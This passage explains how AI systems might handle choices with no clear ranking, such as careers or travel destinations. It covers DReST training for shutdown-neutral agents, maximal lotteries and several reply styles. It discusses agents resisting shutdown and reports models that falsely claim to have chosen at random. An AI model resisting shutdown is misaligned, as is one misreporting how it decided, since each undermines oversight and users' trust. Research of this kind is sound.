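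The method may be more useful for finding options to put in the pool, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that asking a model for all the answers it can give works about as well or better for this purpose. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request scored 92.8 per cent for coverage and a version of Verbalized Sampling scored 87.2 per cent.

### Training an agent to randomize

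Another approach is to teach agents to make random choices. Researchers have tried this in work on the shutdown problem, which is how to build useful agents that don't resist being switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, building on proposals by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. They want agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length, where a history is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. An agent should prefer a better short history to a worse short one, but have no preference between a short history and a long one.

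This resembles the small-improvement pattern, because making the long history slightly better should not decide the choice. But here even a huge improvement should not decide it, whereas a large enough raise would eventually persuade a person torn between law and art.

The training uses a reward called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), which gives the agent less reward when it keeps choosing trajectories of the same length. The agent gets the most reward by varying the length and doing well within each length. A score called Neutrality measures how much the agent varies the length, and is highest when every possible length is equally likely. In gridworlds, which are simple simulated environments made of squares, the trained agents came close to the best possible scores for both Neutrality and usefulness.

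These results show that training can produce nearly even choices when the designers know in advance which options the agent should leave unranked. They don't show that the agent can recognize unranked options itself. An agent that remembered its earlier choices might earn the same reward by alternating, as Foster's models did. To train an assistant this way on careers, someone would also have to decide which careers to treat as unranked for which people, whereas identifying different lengths requires no such decision.

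### When people disagree with each other

Designers may also want to randomize because different people rank the options differently. They could use maximal lotteries, a method from voting theory that Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965. Suppose a third of users rank law above art above nursing, a third rank art above nursing above law, and the rest rank nursing above law above art. Two thirds then prefer law to art, two thirds prefer art to nursing, and two thirds prefer nursing to law, so a majority would prefer another career to whichever one the assistant names.

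A maximal lottery sets the odds so that no other option or lottery would beat it in a head-to-head vote. Here each career gets one chance in three. But if 51 per cent of users preferred law to each alternative, law would win every time, so the method doesn't give minorities a proportional chance.

Every user in the example still has a clear ranking of the options, and an assistant talking to one of them could follow that user's ranking. Holding such a vote among the models in Wang's ensemble would not be safe either. A designer who included two models that favour affordability and one that favours architecture would give Lisbon a majority, although the number of models on each side means nothing.

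### Four replies to the same question

The person who cannot rank careers in law and art might ask an AI assistant to choose. In principle, the assistant could resolve the choice by changing its own aims until it preferred one career. Wang knows of no technology that lets an AI system do this the way people do, and warns that an agent free to revise its aims might come to pursue goals that conflict with ours. It also would not help the person, who would learn only which career the assistant had come to prefer.

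That leaves four replies an assistant could give today. The first is to name one career and give reasons for it, without mentioning that neither career was better. This hidden pick is short and gives the person what they asked for, but it may depend on the assistant's training or on which career the person mentioned first.

A model that says "I chose at random" is still hiding its pick unless it actually made a random draw. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) examined answers to five tests of social bias in which models said they had chosen randomly. Answers counted as random if 45 to 55 per cent of them went to one side. One model's supposedly random answers favoured the same side 70 to 98 per cent of the time, and instructions to answer randomly hardly helped.

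A disclosed draw with a real random generator avoids this and keeps the assistant's leanings out of the result. Wang notes that randomizing breaks the causal link between an agent's internal state and its choice, and so partly releases the agent from accountability. The company that chose the pool of options and the odds is still accountable for them. A draw's greater weakness is that it gives the person no information about either career. Wang considers a draw entirely appropriate for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, but often unfitting for a choice as grave as the one Sartre's student faced.

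Describing both careers in random order gives the person something to think about and leaves the decision to them. Software should draw the order, for the reasons above, but one career still gets more exposure by coming first. The assistant's leanings can also show in the descriptions. If it writes about a lawyer's salary and an artist's debts, shuffling the two paragraphs changes little. A company could check for this by generating many answers in both orders and having people judge which career each answer favours.

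The assistant could also ask, "If the law firm paid 5 per cent more, would that settle it?" If it would, the careers were probably close to equal, or the person already leaned towards law. If it would not, the assistant can ask whether any missing information would help, which may reveal that the person is mainly uncertain. Chang would have a machine turn to a human in any hard choice, and questions like these can also help the assistant learn why the choice is hard. Wang says behavioural data cannot reveal these distinctions.

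Questions can influence people's choices, and this one draws attention to money, so the assistant should also ask about an improvement to the artistic career, such as a free studio. Some people will find any question tiresome, especially about something as small as a weekend destination.

For a career, the assistant should ask the question first, even though it takes an extra minute, because the other replies are appropriate only if the careers really are unranked for this person. If they are, the assistant can describe both in random order and make a draw if the person still wants one. For Lisbon or Barcelona, it can reasonably start with the draw, as long as it uses a real random generator and says so. A hidden pick is the hardest reply to defend in either case, since a disclosed draw is just as quick and doesn't present one option as better.
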